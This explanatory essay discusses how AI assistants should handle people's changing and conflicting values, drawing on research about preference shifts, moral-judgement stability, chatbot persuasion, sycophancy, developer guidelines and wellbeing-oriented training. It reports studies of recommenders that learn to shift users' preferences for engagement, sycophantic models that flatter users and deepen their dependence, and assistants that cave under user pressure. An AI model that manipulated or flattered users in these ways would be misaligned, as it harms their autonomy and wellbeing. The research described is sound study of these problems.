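*Constrained real-time reward* lets the AI please the person at each step, as long as it does not alter how she changes. But nearly all help alters people a little. Finding the tennis player a new coach might make her more ambitious, and curing her knee might make her more adventurous, so the assistant could do neither. In most of the paper's examples, this objective allows only inaction or something very similar.

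*Myopic reward* counts only the next step, so the AI has no reason to invest in changing anybody. But it also leads the AI to keep serving clickbait, which people like now and resent later. A longer horizon can account for the resulting loss of trust, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon brings back Bob's problem, though, so no length is safe in every case. A myopic assistant would also be bad at anything that takes months, such as preparing someone for a tournament.

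Under *privileged reward*, designers pick one version of the person and the assistant serves it throughout. They might choose the person she would be if she knew more and thought faster, roughly what Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as "coherent extrapolated volition". If they choose well, the results may be excellent. But they have to choose without being able to ask the wiser Alice what she thinks of fast food. Even a good choice can make the person less like the version it serves. If the designers treat the ambitious Derek as the real one, their system will turn him into the miserable Derek.

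### A veto for every version

The last objective, *ParetoUD*, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".) It has two stages. The assistant first discards every policy that some version of the person thinks worse than inaction, keeping *π* only if

*U_θ*(*π*) ≥ *U_θ*(inaction) for every *θ* that some policy could bring about

From what is left, it then chooses a policy that is Pareto-optimal, with the versions of the person in the place of separate values.

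For example, the rule applies to Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook thinks cooking is best and the future teacher thinks teaching is best, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. But the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst result, so the assistant may encourage either career. It doesn't have to compare one version's scores with another's, which avoids the problem of Bob's −10,000.

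The rule often permits only inaction, because every other policy fails the first stage if even one version of the person prefers inaction to all of them. The original Bob is such a version, and in his case the rule protects him. Another is the tired Diana in Carroll and colleagues' example, who is scrolling on her couch when her AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, although energetic Diana wants them even for times when she is tired. ParetoUD therefore never lets the trainer nudge her.

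The rule would be even harder for a more capable assistant to satisfy, because it counts every version of the person that the assistant could bring about, including versions it doesn't intend to create. A sufficiently persuasive assistant could turn the tennis player into someone who hated sport and wanted nothing to do with AI. That version of her would always prefer that the assistant do nothing, so she would veto the new coach and the knee operation. The designers could tell the assistant to ignore far-fetched versions, but then they would again be choosing which versions count.

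It is also unclear what inaction means for an assistant that has run someone's life for ten years. If it stopped overnight, nobody would pay their rent, and almost any plan would look acceptable compared with that.

### Why the scores can't settle it

Diana's example has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. She scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10 when she is tired, and at +100 and −100 when she is energetic. The nudge changes her just as the conspiracy theory changes Bob. Many people would nevertheless say that the trainer should nudge Diana and the other system should leave Bob alone. If they are right, no objective that depends only on the scores and on how actions change the person can get both cases right, because the two cases are identical in those respects.

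A critic could say this only shows the model leaves something out, and I think that is true. Bob comes to believe false things, whereas Diana gets off the couch. But to add this to the model, designers have to decide which differences between people's changes matter, and that is an ethical judgement rather than a measurement.

The examples are small, and they assume that the designers already know how every version of the person would score everything. They show that each objective can go badly wrong, but they don't show how often it would with real users. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing values. If Alice asked for fast food, a friend who had promised to keep her off it would probably tease her, ask whether she meant it, and go along with her if she did.

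### How stable are people's judgements?

The friend would need to know whether Alice had really changed her mind. People can give different answers to the same question for no good reason, so an assistant shouldn't treat every reversal as a new version of the person.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts about a patient, such as the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order each time so that people wouldn't remember them. The study had 1,410 participants, and the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers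 in at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They did so less often when nearly all the facts favoured the same patient. These figures are shares of answers, not of people, so they don't mean that a fifth of participants changed their moral views.

To test whether people's reasoning had shifted, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Each model estimated how much each fact about the patients mattered to the person. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. The researchers then divided people into four groups.

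| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the facts they cared about most |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept changing how much each fact mattered |

The table splits people at the median of each measure, so about half count as unstable on each one, however steady the group was as a whole. It therefore can't show how common real moral change is.

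The choices alone also cannot separate learning from noise. Someone who uses fewer facts by the fifth session may have worked out what she cares about, or she may be tired of the kidney questions. Keswani and colleagues say that an AI should follow her in the first case and perhaps not in the second, and that researchers would need to collect people's reasons to tell the cases apart. The repeated pairs could help a little. A session took about 22 minutes, so someone who contradicts herself within one has probably not changed her values. An analyst could use those contradictions to estimate the noise and see how much more people's choices change between sessions. The main stability score combines changes within sessions and between them.

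The instability affected AI systems trained on the answers. One kind of model, trained separately for each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, its errors also increased as its training data got older, and the increase was clear in three of four tests. But the study lasted days, and laypeople made the choices with no real patients involved, so we can't infer from it how much someone's values change over twenty years.

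### What should Alice's assistant do?

A single reversal is weak evidence that someone has changed. Suppose that on hard questions Alice departs from her settled view 20% of the time, as people did with the least stable kidney pairs, and that the assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that her view has really changed since she made the rule. If she asks for fast food once, the chance that she has changed rises to only about 17%:

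0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

If the assistant asks her on three separate days and she gives the new answer each time, the probability rises to about 77%. This assumes her lapses are independent. Answers she gave on three hungry evenings in a row would be much weaker evidence than answers she gave on three calm mornings.

The stakes matter too. One burger does little harm, so the assistant could ask Alice whether she means it and then order the food. It should act more slowly if she wants to do something that no later version of her could undo. If the Russian's wife were unsure about him, she could at least wait until spring.

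Alice could also have specified how a later version of herself could overrule her first request. For example, she could have asked the assistant to refuse her unhealthy food unless she asked for it on three mornings in the same month. Hungry Alice would then have to wait, but an Alice who had really changed her mind could end the rule within days. The earlier Alice would have agreed to these terms, and the later Alice would have little reason to feel trapped by them.

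Bob would pass the same test, however. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories on any morning, so his steady requests don't prove that the system that made him one served him well.

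## May the assistant change a person's values so that they no longer conflict?

The system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist changed his values because the new Bob was easier to please. An assistant might also change someone's values openly and with good intentions. A conflict between two values ends when the person stops holding one of them. If the assistant can't give the tennis player real contests without defeats, it could make her indifferent to losing.

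### Does dropping one value satisfy the rest?

Plan A, the full-time tour, scored 10 for achievement and 1 for calm. Suppose the assistant removes her wish for calm and sends her on tour. Achievement still scores 10, and she has no conflict left because she no longer cares about calm. But by the values she started with, the year scores (10, 1), the same as if the assistant had sent her on tour without changing her. The result seems better only because the assistant has stopped counting the 1.

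A change in her can still serve her original values if it improves something she already valued. If she slept better on tour once she stopped worrying about her ranking, the year might score 3 for calm, and the change would be a means to an end, like curing her knee.

Making her indifferent to losing does worse on this test. If she wins twenty of her thirty matches, the treatment turns none of the ten losses into wins. She would probably lose more, since someone who doesn't mind losing has little reason to chase a wide ball in the third set. In Suits's terms, she might become a trifler, and then her matches would no longer be real contests. The treatment would damage the value it was supposed to protect, while shortening her misery after a defeat wouldn't have to.

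### Therapy, school and growing up

People change each other's values all the time, often for the better. Suppose a man values his friends but cares so much about never looking foolish that he avoids parties. If a therapist helps him care less about this, and a year later he is dancing at a wedding, few people would say the therapist had betrayed him.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects similar cases. Aristotle thought moral education should shape desires through habit, schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want cigarettes less. Values also change with age. Adolescents are especially drawn to novelty and their peers' approval, while older people tend to put more weight on close relationships. An assistant would not be helping people if it kept their values as they were at sixteen.

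Leaving values alone isn't neutral either. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and risk. If a girl's family taught her that ambition was unbecoming, an assistant that refuses to change her values protects her family's influence on them.

Therapy and teaching support some value change, but therapists and teachers work slowly and often fail. Their clients and pupils can argue, refuse to cooperate or stop attending. A superintelligent assistant might succeed every time, so the comparison is fair only if its user can resist it as easily as they can resist a therapist or teacher.

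### Sour grapes and consent

The philosopher Jon Elster discussed a less admirable kind of change in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for cases like this, where people stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing why. He distinguished this from character planning, in which people deliberately try to change their own desires.

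The tennis player is planning her own character if she asks the assistant to help her mind losing less. But if the assistant quietly criticizes competitive sport whenever she loses, it is giving her sour grapes. The fox really couldn't reach the grapes, whereas the assistant might change what the player values while she could still improve, because that was easier than finding her a better coach.

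Asking for her consent prevents secret changes, but her contentment afterwards still wouldn't show that the change was good. Suppose she agrees on Monday to a treatment that will make her indifferent to losing. By Tuesday, she will no longer have the values that might have led her to complain. She will be content, but the treatment would have made her content whether or not it was a good idea.

Gradual treatment can make this worse. Suppose the assistant offers each week to reduce her wish to win by a tenth of what remains, and she always agrees. After twenty weeks, about 12% of the wish is left (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Each time she agreed after the first, she already cared less about what she was giving up. The assistant could guard against this by asking her at the start how far she would want to go, and stopping there.

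### Wanting to want something else

A *second-order preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* made the idea central to his account of free will. One of his examples is an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Removing the craving would resolve a conflict he already has, in the way he wants it resolved.

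This suggests that the assistant should change a value only if its owner would rather not have it. This rule handles some cases well. Two tennis players may both hate losing, but one wishes she didn't, because it spoils her weekends, while the other is proud of it, because she thinks it made her a good player. The assistant could help the first player change but should leave the second alone.

The rule doesn't settle the matter. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire, so it isn't clear why it should take priority over the others. A person who wishes she cared less about her work may only be tired. Second-order preferences can also be adaptive. A girl whose family disapproved of ambition, for example, may sincerely wish she had none. An assistant that can change whether someone wants to win can also change how she feels about wanting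 it, so her wish to change is better evidence if she had it before the assistant raised the subject.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that human values are malleable. The series it belongs to, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, holds that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. In the series, legitimacy depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new values are good.

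Two of Ammann's characters come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members. Ammann suggests that the changes differ in how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A third case falls somewhere in between. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation algorithm keeps supplying videos about it.

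By this standard, the tennis player could learn to mind losing less through coaching that she can quit halfway, but a drug that changed her irreversibly overnight would be suspect even if she asked for it. That may be too strict, and Ammann offers the account as provisional. Someone giving up alcohol might reasonably ask a clinic to make it hard for her to leave during the worst week, which suggests that people can sometimes direct a change by deciding in advance not to be able to interrupt it.

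The second half of Ammann's claim is easy to overlook. If an assistant reminded the tennis player of her January ambitions every morning, it could stop her from outgrowing tennis.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran try to turn such standards into limits on an AI system. They describe preferences in four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity (including long-term commitments) and abstract values. The tennis player wants to stay in on a wet evening, aims to make the regional team, thinks of herself as a competitor, and values achievement.

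In their model, what happens next depends on the state of the world, the person's preferences *θ* and beliefs, the AI's action, and how the AI presents information and options. The system estimates the person's wellbeing over a whole period and tries to improve it, but it may use only policies that meet five requirements. The last column of the table below gives a simple way to check each requirement.

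| Requirement | What it limits | A practical check |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers | Ask about wants, goals and values separately, and compare the choices they favour |
| Reflective endorsement | Regret at the end of the period | Ask the person afterwards |
| Bounded influence | How far the system moves her preferences | Compare people with and without the system |
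| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences | Score her predictions against what happens |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options when the system is unsure what she wants | See whether she can still reverse course |

Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest to check. Suppose the tennis player is 90% sure that her friends think less of her when she loses, but they don't. The squared error of her belief is 0.81, and it falls to 0.04 if an honest conversation reduces her confidence to 20%. She may also come to hate losing less, even though the assistant has only corrected a mistake.

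One measure of inner coherence that Kanwal and Tran suggest is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 (identical) to 1. If her short-term wants favour resting over training by 80% to 20%, and her values favour training by the same margin, the divergence is about 0.28. The assistant can reduce it to zero by making her want to train or by making her stop valuing achievement. Kanwal and Tran's own example revises a goal to fit a deeper commitment, but the measure doesn't distinguish between changing her wants and changing her values. It also compares layers, so it could miss a conflict between achievement and calm, which are both in the top layer.

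Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the assistant may have shaped the preferences that judge it. It therefore depends on bounded influence to rule that out. For bounded influence, let *Δₜ* be the distance at time *t* between her expected preferences with the system and with some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. The limits are

*Δ₀* + *Δ₁* + … + *Δ_T* ≤ *B* and *Δₜ* ≤ *δ* at every *t*

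Neither limit works quite as intended. Suppose the assistant reduces the weight she gives to winning from 0.8 to 0.7, where it stays, and that it would otherwise have remained at 0.8. The gap of 0.1 counts again every month, so a budget of 1.2 runs out after a year even though nothing else has changed. Kanwal and Tran mean the second limit to control the speed of change, but it restricts the size of the gap. With *δ* at 0.1, the assistant could never move the weight 0.2 away from where it would otherwise have been, even over twenty years. A speed limit would have to compare each month's gap with the previous month's.

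The choice of baseline is also a moral one. Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention protects them from manipulation but is inadequate for someone who is already addicted. Their paper reports no experiments and does not settle the baseline, the distance measure or the size of any limit.

Nobody can observe how one person would have developed without her assistant, but researchers can randomly assign many people to different systems and compare the groups.

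### Simulated users

In an early attempt to measure how recommender systems influence users' preferences, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever the system made convenient (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*). Users chose more predictably when their preferences fell within either of two regions of the preference space, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting their preferences there.

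The table shows total scores over ten steps. The same choices get three scores: by the preferences users had at the time, by those they started with, and by those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
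| Looks further ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks further ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by changing its users, who ended up choosing things they would have disliked before. The penalty worked by adding the last two scores to what the system was trying to increase, but it reduced engagement somewhat. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built the incentive into the simulation, so the results show that such a system can learn to shift preferences, but not that real recommenders do. They also warn that such a penalty can discourage harmless changes.

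### Experiments with people

Chatbots can shift people's moral judgements when instructed to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Each person discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations about four others with a second chatbot. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

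Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 just after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Among the 26 whom it tried to make stricter, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

These shifts are sizeable, but the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer again. The neutral conversations mixed high and low ratings, so any such drift would largely cancel out in their average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. The standardised effects range from 0.18 standard deviations for the overall index just after the conversation to more than 2 for strictness at the follow-up. The study measured verdicts on particular acts,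 which can change while a person's values stay the same.

A chatbot may shift a person's priorities even when told not to steer them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city. For the second dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. After each dilemma, everyone answered questions based on Schwartz's circle of values.

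People who had chatted with an AI put more weight on personal values relative to social ones than people who had read the fixed text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of it came from values such as achievement and power, while raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell. By the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain part of the effect.

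Preferences about AI itself can shift for longer. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 944 people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then talked for five minutes with a partner assigned mostly at random. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with an AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human.

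A short conversation with a stranger seems to have done more to change people's minds than a short conversation with an AI. Based on the reported group sizes, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second preferred AI before they started. The AI conversations raised the overall preference for AI by only about 2 percentage points, while the human conversations lowered it by about 17.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The change depended on the topic that participants had been given at random:

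| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Everyone in the study used AI, so the study can't show how people would have changed without it. But the differences between topics are good evidence that the content of the conversations mattered. The shift isn't necessarily bad, because someone who finds that talking to an AI helps has learned something and may reasonably want to do it again.

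*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives more reason to worry. It describes randomised trials with 3,534 people, using models adjusted to seek a relationship with the user to different degrees. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, yet showed more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. The month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health. As with Parfit's addictive drug, a system could create a desire and satisfy it more and more while people enjoyed it less.

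These findings affect how an assistant should check whether the tennis player wants to mind losing less. If it asks her at the end of a long talk about defeat, the talk may have partly influenced her answer. The assistant could ask her before the talk and again a week later, and suggest that she discuss it with her old doubles partner, who knows what she was like before and isn't offering her a treatment.

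## What should an assistant do when it cannot satisfy every value, and what do today's assistants do?

On Thursday night, after three defeats in a row, the tennis player tells her assistant to withdraw her from Saturday's tournament. In January she told it she wanted to make the regional team, and she probably won't if she misses this tournament. But she also values calm, and a fourth defeat would badly disturb it. The assistant can't satisfy all her values this weekend, so what should it do?

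An existing assistant could face this request, since fulfilling it only requires sending an email. Its response would depend on what its developers want and what its training rewards, which can differ.

### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It lists five things Claude should pay attention to when someone gives it a task.

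| Consideration | Anthropic's example | Thursday night |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several | She wants to be out of the tournament |
| Final goals | Someone with one bug probably wants the whole program to work | She wants to make the team |
| Unstated standards | A programmer probably doesn't want the code in another language | She would want the email to be polite |
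| Autonomy | Claude can object to a way of fixing a bug but should respect the user's choice | It is her tournament to miss |
| Wellbeing | Someone whose boss may fire them over the code may be under stress | Three defeats have upset her |

Anthropic wants Claude to balance these considerations but doesn't assign them weights, because it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. Its guidance on autonomy is the most definite, and suggests that Claude should mention the regional team and then send the email if she still wants to withdraw.

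Anthropic also asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Claude shouldn't flatter people or encourage them to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Similarly, the tennis player may be happy never to book another hotel herself, but she might be dismayed to find she could no longer choose her own tactics.

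OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI announced an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it said it wanted to balance users' autonomy against precautions that keep its models from facilitating harm or abuse. It also wanted a warm, empathetic and helpful style by default, and it endorsed the idea that AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions.

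Missing a tennis tournament isn't harm or abuse in any ordinary sense, so a model with only these aims would probably send the email and be kind about it. The announcement describes balancing a user's freedom against harm, whereas Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh what she wants now against what is good for her later. But the announcement is too short to show how the full Model Spec handles conflicts among a person's own wishes.

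Both companies are describing their intentions. Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

### Why ratings favour the immediate wish

Suppose raters compare two answers to the tennis player as part of an assistant's training. One tells her that she deserves a rest and withdraws her, and the other first reminds her about the team. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer the comforting answer, the usual method gives it a reward about 0.85 higher, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. That difference would stay the same even if most players who got the comforting answer regretted it a month later, because nobody recorded the regret.

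A thoughtful rater could still look ahead and prefer the reminder. But Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such ratings put too much weight on immediate comfort and smooth conversation. They add that companies have a commercial reason to favour the same qualities, because they want users to keep coming back. In one of their examples, a user keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant keeps replying that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply may be good on its own, so rating single answers would not penalise it, even though several weeks of such replies may have kept the user from looking honestly at the relationship.

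Developers could measure how replies affect people later, but this is much harder. Suppose a certain kind of reply raises people's satisfaction with life a month later by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, and that scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 2. A developer would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need only about 47 comparisons, which it can collect in an afternoon, to have the same chance of detecting that 70% of raters prefer one answer to another.

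Users also give developers conflicting signals. Anderson and colleagues point out that people complained when an OpenAI model was too flattering, and again when its replacement seemed cold. Some of these complaints may have come from different people, but one person can easily want both comfort and candour.

### Advice and flattery

Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues whose title gives its main findings: *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. This is a good reason not to treat people's willingness to follow advice as proof that the advice was good.

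But it doesn't show that the advice failed to serve people's values. Someone who follows an assistant's advice to visit her difficult father every week may be no happier, but may be acting on something she cares about a great deal. Her wellbeing score would then be the same as if the advice had been useless.

The evidence on flattery is more worrying. Anderson and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which models endorsed questionable ways of seeing a situation far more often than people did. A 2026 paper in *Science*, also by Cheng and colleagues, reports that sycophantic models made users more dependent on them and reduced users' intentions to help others or repair relationships. According to Kelley and Riedl's *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), an earlier version of that paper found that users came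 to see their own behaviour as more righteous and were less willing to mend a quarrel.

Suppose the tennis player has argued with her old doubles partner, and her assistant agrees that the partner was being unfair. She feels better, but she may put off an apology she owes. The assistant has favoured her comfort over her friendship without telling her there was a choice. She might refuse to apologise on Monday and still do it on Friday, but that becomes less likely if she goes back to the assistant each day in between and hears that she was right.

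In more extreme cases, the user asks for candour and still doesn't get it. Anderson and colleagues describe a news report about a man who spent days absorbed in a grand theory while an assistant encouraged him. He asked it for sanity checks and told it he was under stress, but the conversation carried on as before. We can't tell from one report how common this is.

### When the user keeps pushing

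Kelley and Riedl built GoalPref-Bench, a test with 250 scenarios in which a person's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, on topics such as health and money. In one, someone wants to exercise without getting injured but would rather take on extreme challenges now than build up gradually. A language model wrote each scenario in detail, including facts that the person doesn't know and reasons for the assistant to give in.

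One copy of the model Qwen3 235B then played the assistant, and another played the user. The user had instructions to resist any advice that took effort, play down the difficulties and ask for shortcuts. After each of the conversation's ten rounds, a different model judged whether the assistant had moved away from its original advice and towards the user's preference.

The assistant gave in more often as the conversation went on. In Kelley and Riedl's logistic model, the odds of giving in were multiplied by about 1.4 each round (a coefficient of 0.35). If the assistant gave in 5% of the time in the first round (a made-up starting point), it would give in about 55% of the time by the tenth.

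In some conversations the assistant also saw a short description of the user, with details such as age, job and personality, but this alone made no clear difference. The assistant gave in much more often when the user argued from personal experience. The reported coefficient of 1.53 means the odds of giving in were about 4.6 times as high, although this gap can vary between rounds in the statistical model.

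These results are hard to apply to the tennis player, because the test assumes that the goal is what the user truly wants. She might push back for ten rounds because she is tired, or because she no longer cares about the team. If she explains that she learned of her mother's death at a similar tournament, a good assistant should reconsider its advice. The scoring also counts an assistant as giving in when it stops pushing for a difficult action. An assistant that said "It's your decision, and I'll send the email" might fail, even though Anthropic would probably want Claude to respond that way.

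The experiment shows that persistence can change what an assistant does even when the goal has not changed. But it used only one model and no real users, and people may be less stubborn than a model instructed to be stubborn.

Kelley and Riedl also tested nine models on single replies to questions from Reddit, comparing replies written with and without a description of the user. The table gives the average share of comparisons in which the reply written with the description scored higher, so 50% means the description made no difference.

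| Type of question | More emotional support | More tentative wording | More acceptance of the user's view of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Whether the user was in the wrong | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |

When the models knew something about the user, they were gentler in both kinds of reply. When giving advice, they were also much more likely to question how the user saw the problem. An assistant that knows the tennis player well might therefore comfort her but also ask whether Saturday is really what is bothering her. In debates, models that knew about the user became more open to the user's opinion. A paragraph about Washington, DC, in place of the personal description had no such effects, so the cause wasn't just a longer prompt.

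A language model judged all these comparisons, and developers have since released newer assistants that may behave differently.

### A mode for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer at least one widely available mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. Users would have to turn it on, and the ordinary assistant would remain available for tasks such as coding and summarising. Users could also pick one of three roles.

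| Role | What it does | Thursday night |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | Carries out the request | Sends the email |
| Collaborator | Thinks the problem through with her | Checks with her whether a later tournament could also get her onto the team |
| Coach | Challenges her when it matters and says why | Reminds her that she asked for help making the team, and suggests deciding on Friday |

The roles let an assistant know whether someone wants help or a second opinion, which it often can't tell otherwise. If she chose the coach role in January, the assistant has her permission to argue with her now.

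But she can overrule the coach or switch to the concierge at any time, and she is most likely to do so on Thursday night. The conflict between her January goal and her present wish then becomes a conflict about which role to use. Like Alice with her rule about fast food, she could arrange a delay in advance, so that a switch made late at night would take effect the next morning.

The mode is also less useful when both values are long-term. Anderson and colleagues are mostly concerned with cases where something pleasant now does harm later, such as smoking. The tennis player's case would be like that if she only wanted to avoid a bad Saturday, but she wants a calm life as much as a successful one, and she will still want both in ten years. A coach that always pushed her towards the team would take one side in a conflict between two things she cares about.

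Measuring her wellbeing won't remove the problem of weights. Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires, including the PERMA-Profiler, whose name stands for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. A year on tour might raise her accomplishment score and lower her relationships score. A developer who wanted to train on a single total would have to decide how much each part counts.

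### How developers could train it

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal. The cheapest scores each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as keeping emotional support separate from agreement. The most expensive compares whole conversations by their outcomes, such as whether the user later regretted what she did.

In between, a second model could predict how a conversation will turn out, so that each reply gets credit for changing the prediction. Suppose the model starts by giving the tennis player a 60% chance of being glad about her decision a month later. The assistant's first reply lowers this to 40%, its second raises it to 70%, and a month later she is in fact glad. The credits are

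First reply: 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2
Second reply: 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3
Final result: 1 − 0.7 = 0.3

They add up to 0.4, which is the final result minus the starting prediction. The middle steps cancel out, so the assistant can't raise its total by making the conversation look promising halfway through. The advantage over a single score at the end is that the assistant learns straight away which reply seemed to help.

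Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to choose the result. Aiming for low regret would bring back the incentive to change the person, as in Bob's case. They want training to set explicit limits on manipulation, but such limits work only if developers can recognise manipulation.

They also reply to critics who say developers could leave training alone and change only the product, for instance by adding a button for each role. That would be quicker and easier to reverse, but they argue that a model trained for immediate approval would keep working against its coach setting. This is plausible, and developers could test it by giving the same model a coach prompt and checking whether it still gives in by the tenth round.

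### Looking further ahead

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) want developers to consider the effects of using AI for months or years. They look at four parts of wellbeing: thinking, relationships, emotions, and a person's identity and sense of control. In each, something that helps today may do harm over time. For example, they cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who first became more productive with AI and then gradually lost some of their expertise.

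The tennis player could have the same problem. Suppose she plays 30 matches a year. If the assistant studies her opponents and tells her how to beat them, she wins 18 every year. If she has to work it out herself, she wins 15 in the first year, 16 in the second, and one more each year after that.

| Period | Total wins with advice | Total wins without advice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 90 | 85 |
| 7 years | 126 | 126 |
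| 10 years | 180 | 195 |

An assistant that plans for five years should give her the advice, and one that plans for ten should withhold it, so "long-term" isn't specific enough to be an instruction. Denton and colleagues say developers must therefore be explicit about how far ahead they are looking, whose welfare counts and by what values. They don't say how to choose these, and they argue from other people's research rather than testing a new method.

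They also draw a warning from recommender systems, which choose what people see online. Platforms learned that clicks were a poor guide to what users wanted in the long run, so they started to aim for long-term value, but they often measured it by whether users kept coming back. Usage figures would look the same whether the tennis player used an assistant every day for ten years because it helped her or because she had forgotten how to manage without it.

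An assistant that aims at long-term results also regains the incentive to make her easier to satisfy, so it needs limits on how it may reach those results.

### Norms for a good assistant

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. People's preferences change over time and between situations, and a single score may not capture even one person's values. They accept that learning a score can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as choosing a racket by price and weight. But they argue that a general assistant should follow standards for what makes a good assistant, and that these should be agreed on by the people it affects.

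This works well for some of the tennis player's requests. A good human assistant wouldn't bribe her opponent, even if she wanted him to. He would check before cancelling something she had worked towards all year, keep her doubts about her partner to himself, and tell her if he made a mistake. He can do all of this without knowing how much calm she would give up for a trophy.

The standards of the assistant's role are less helpful once he has checked and she is still undecided, because they don't settle whether she should go on tour. Tan and colleagues could fairly reply that this isn't his decision. The standards establish who should decide, which is useful even when they don't settle what to choose.

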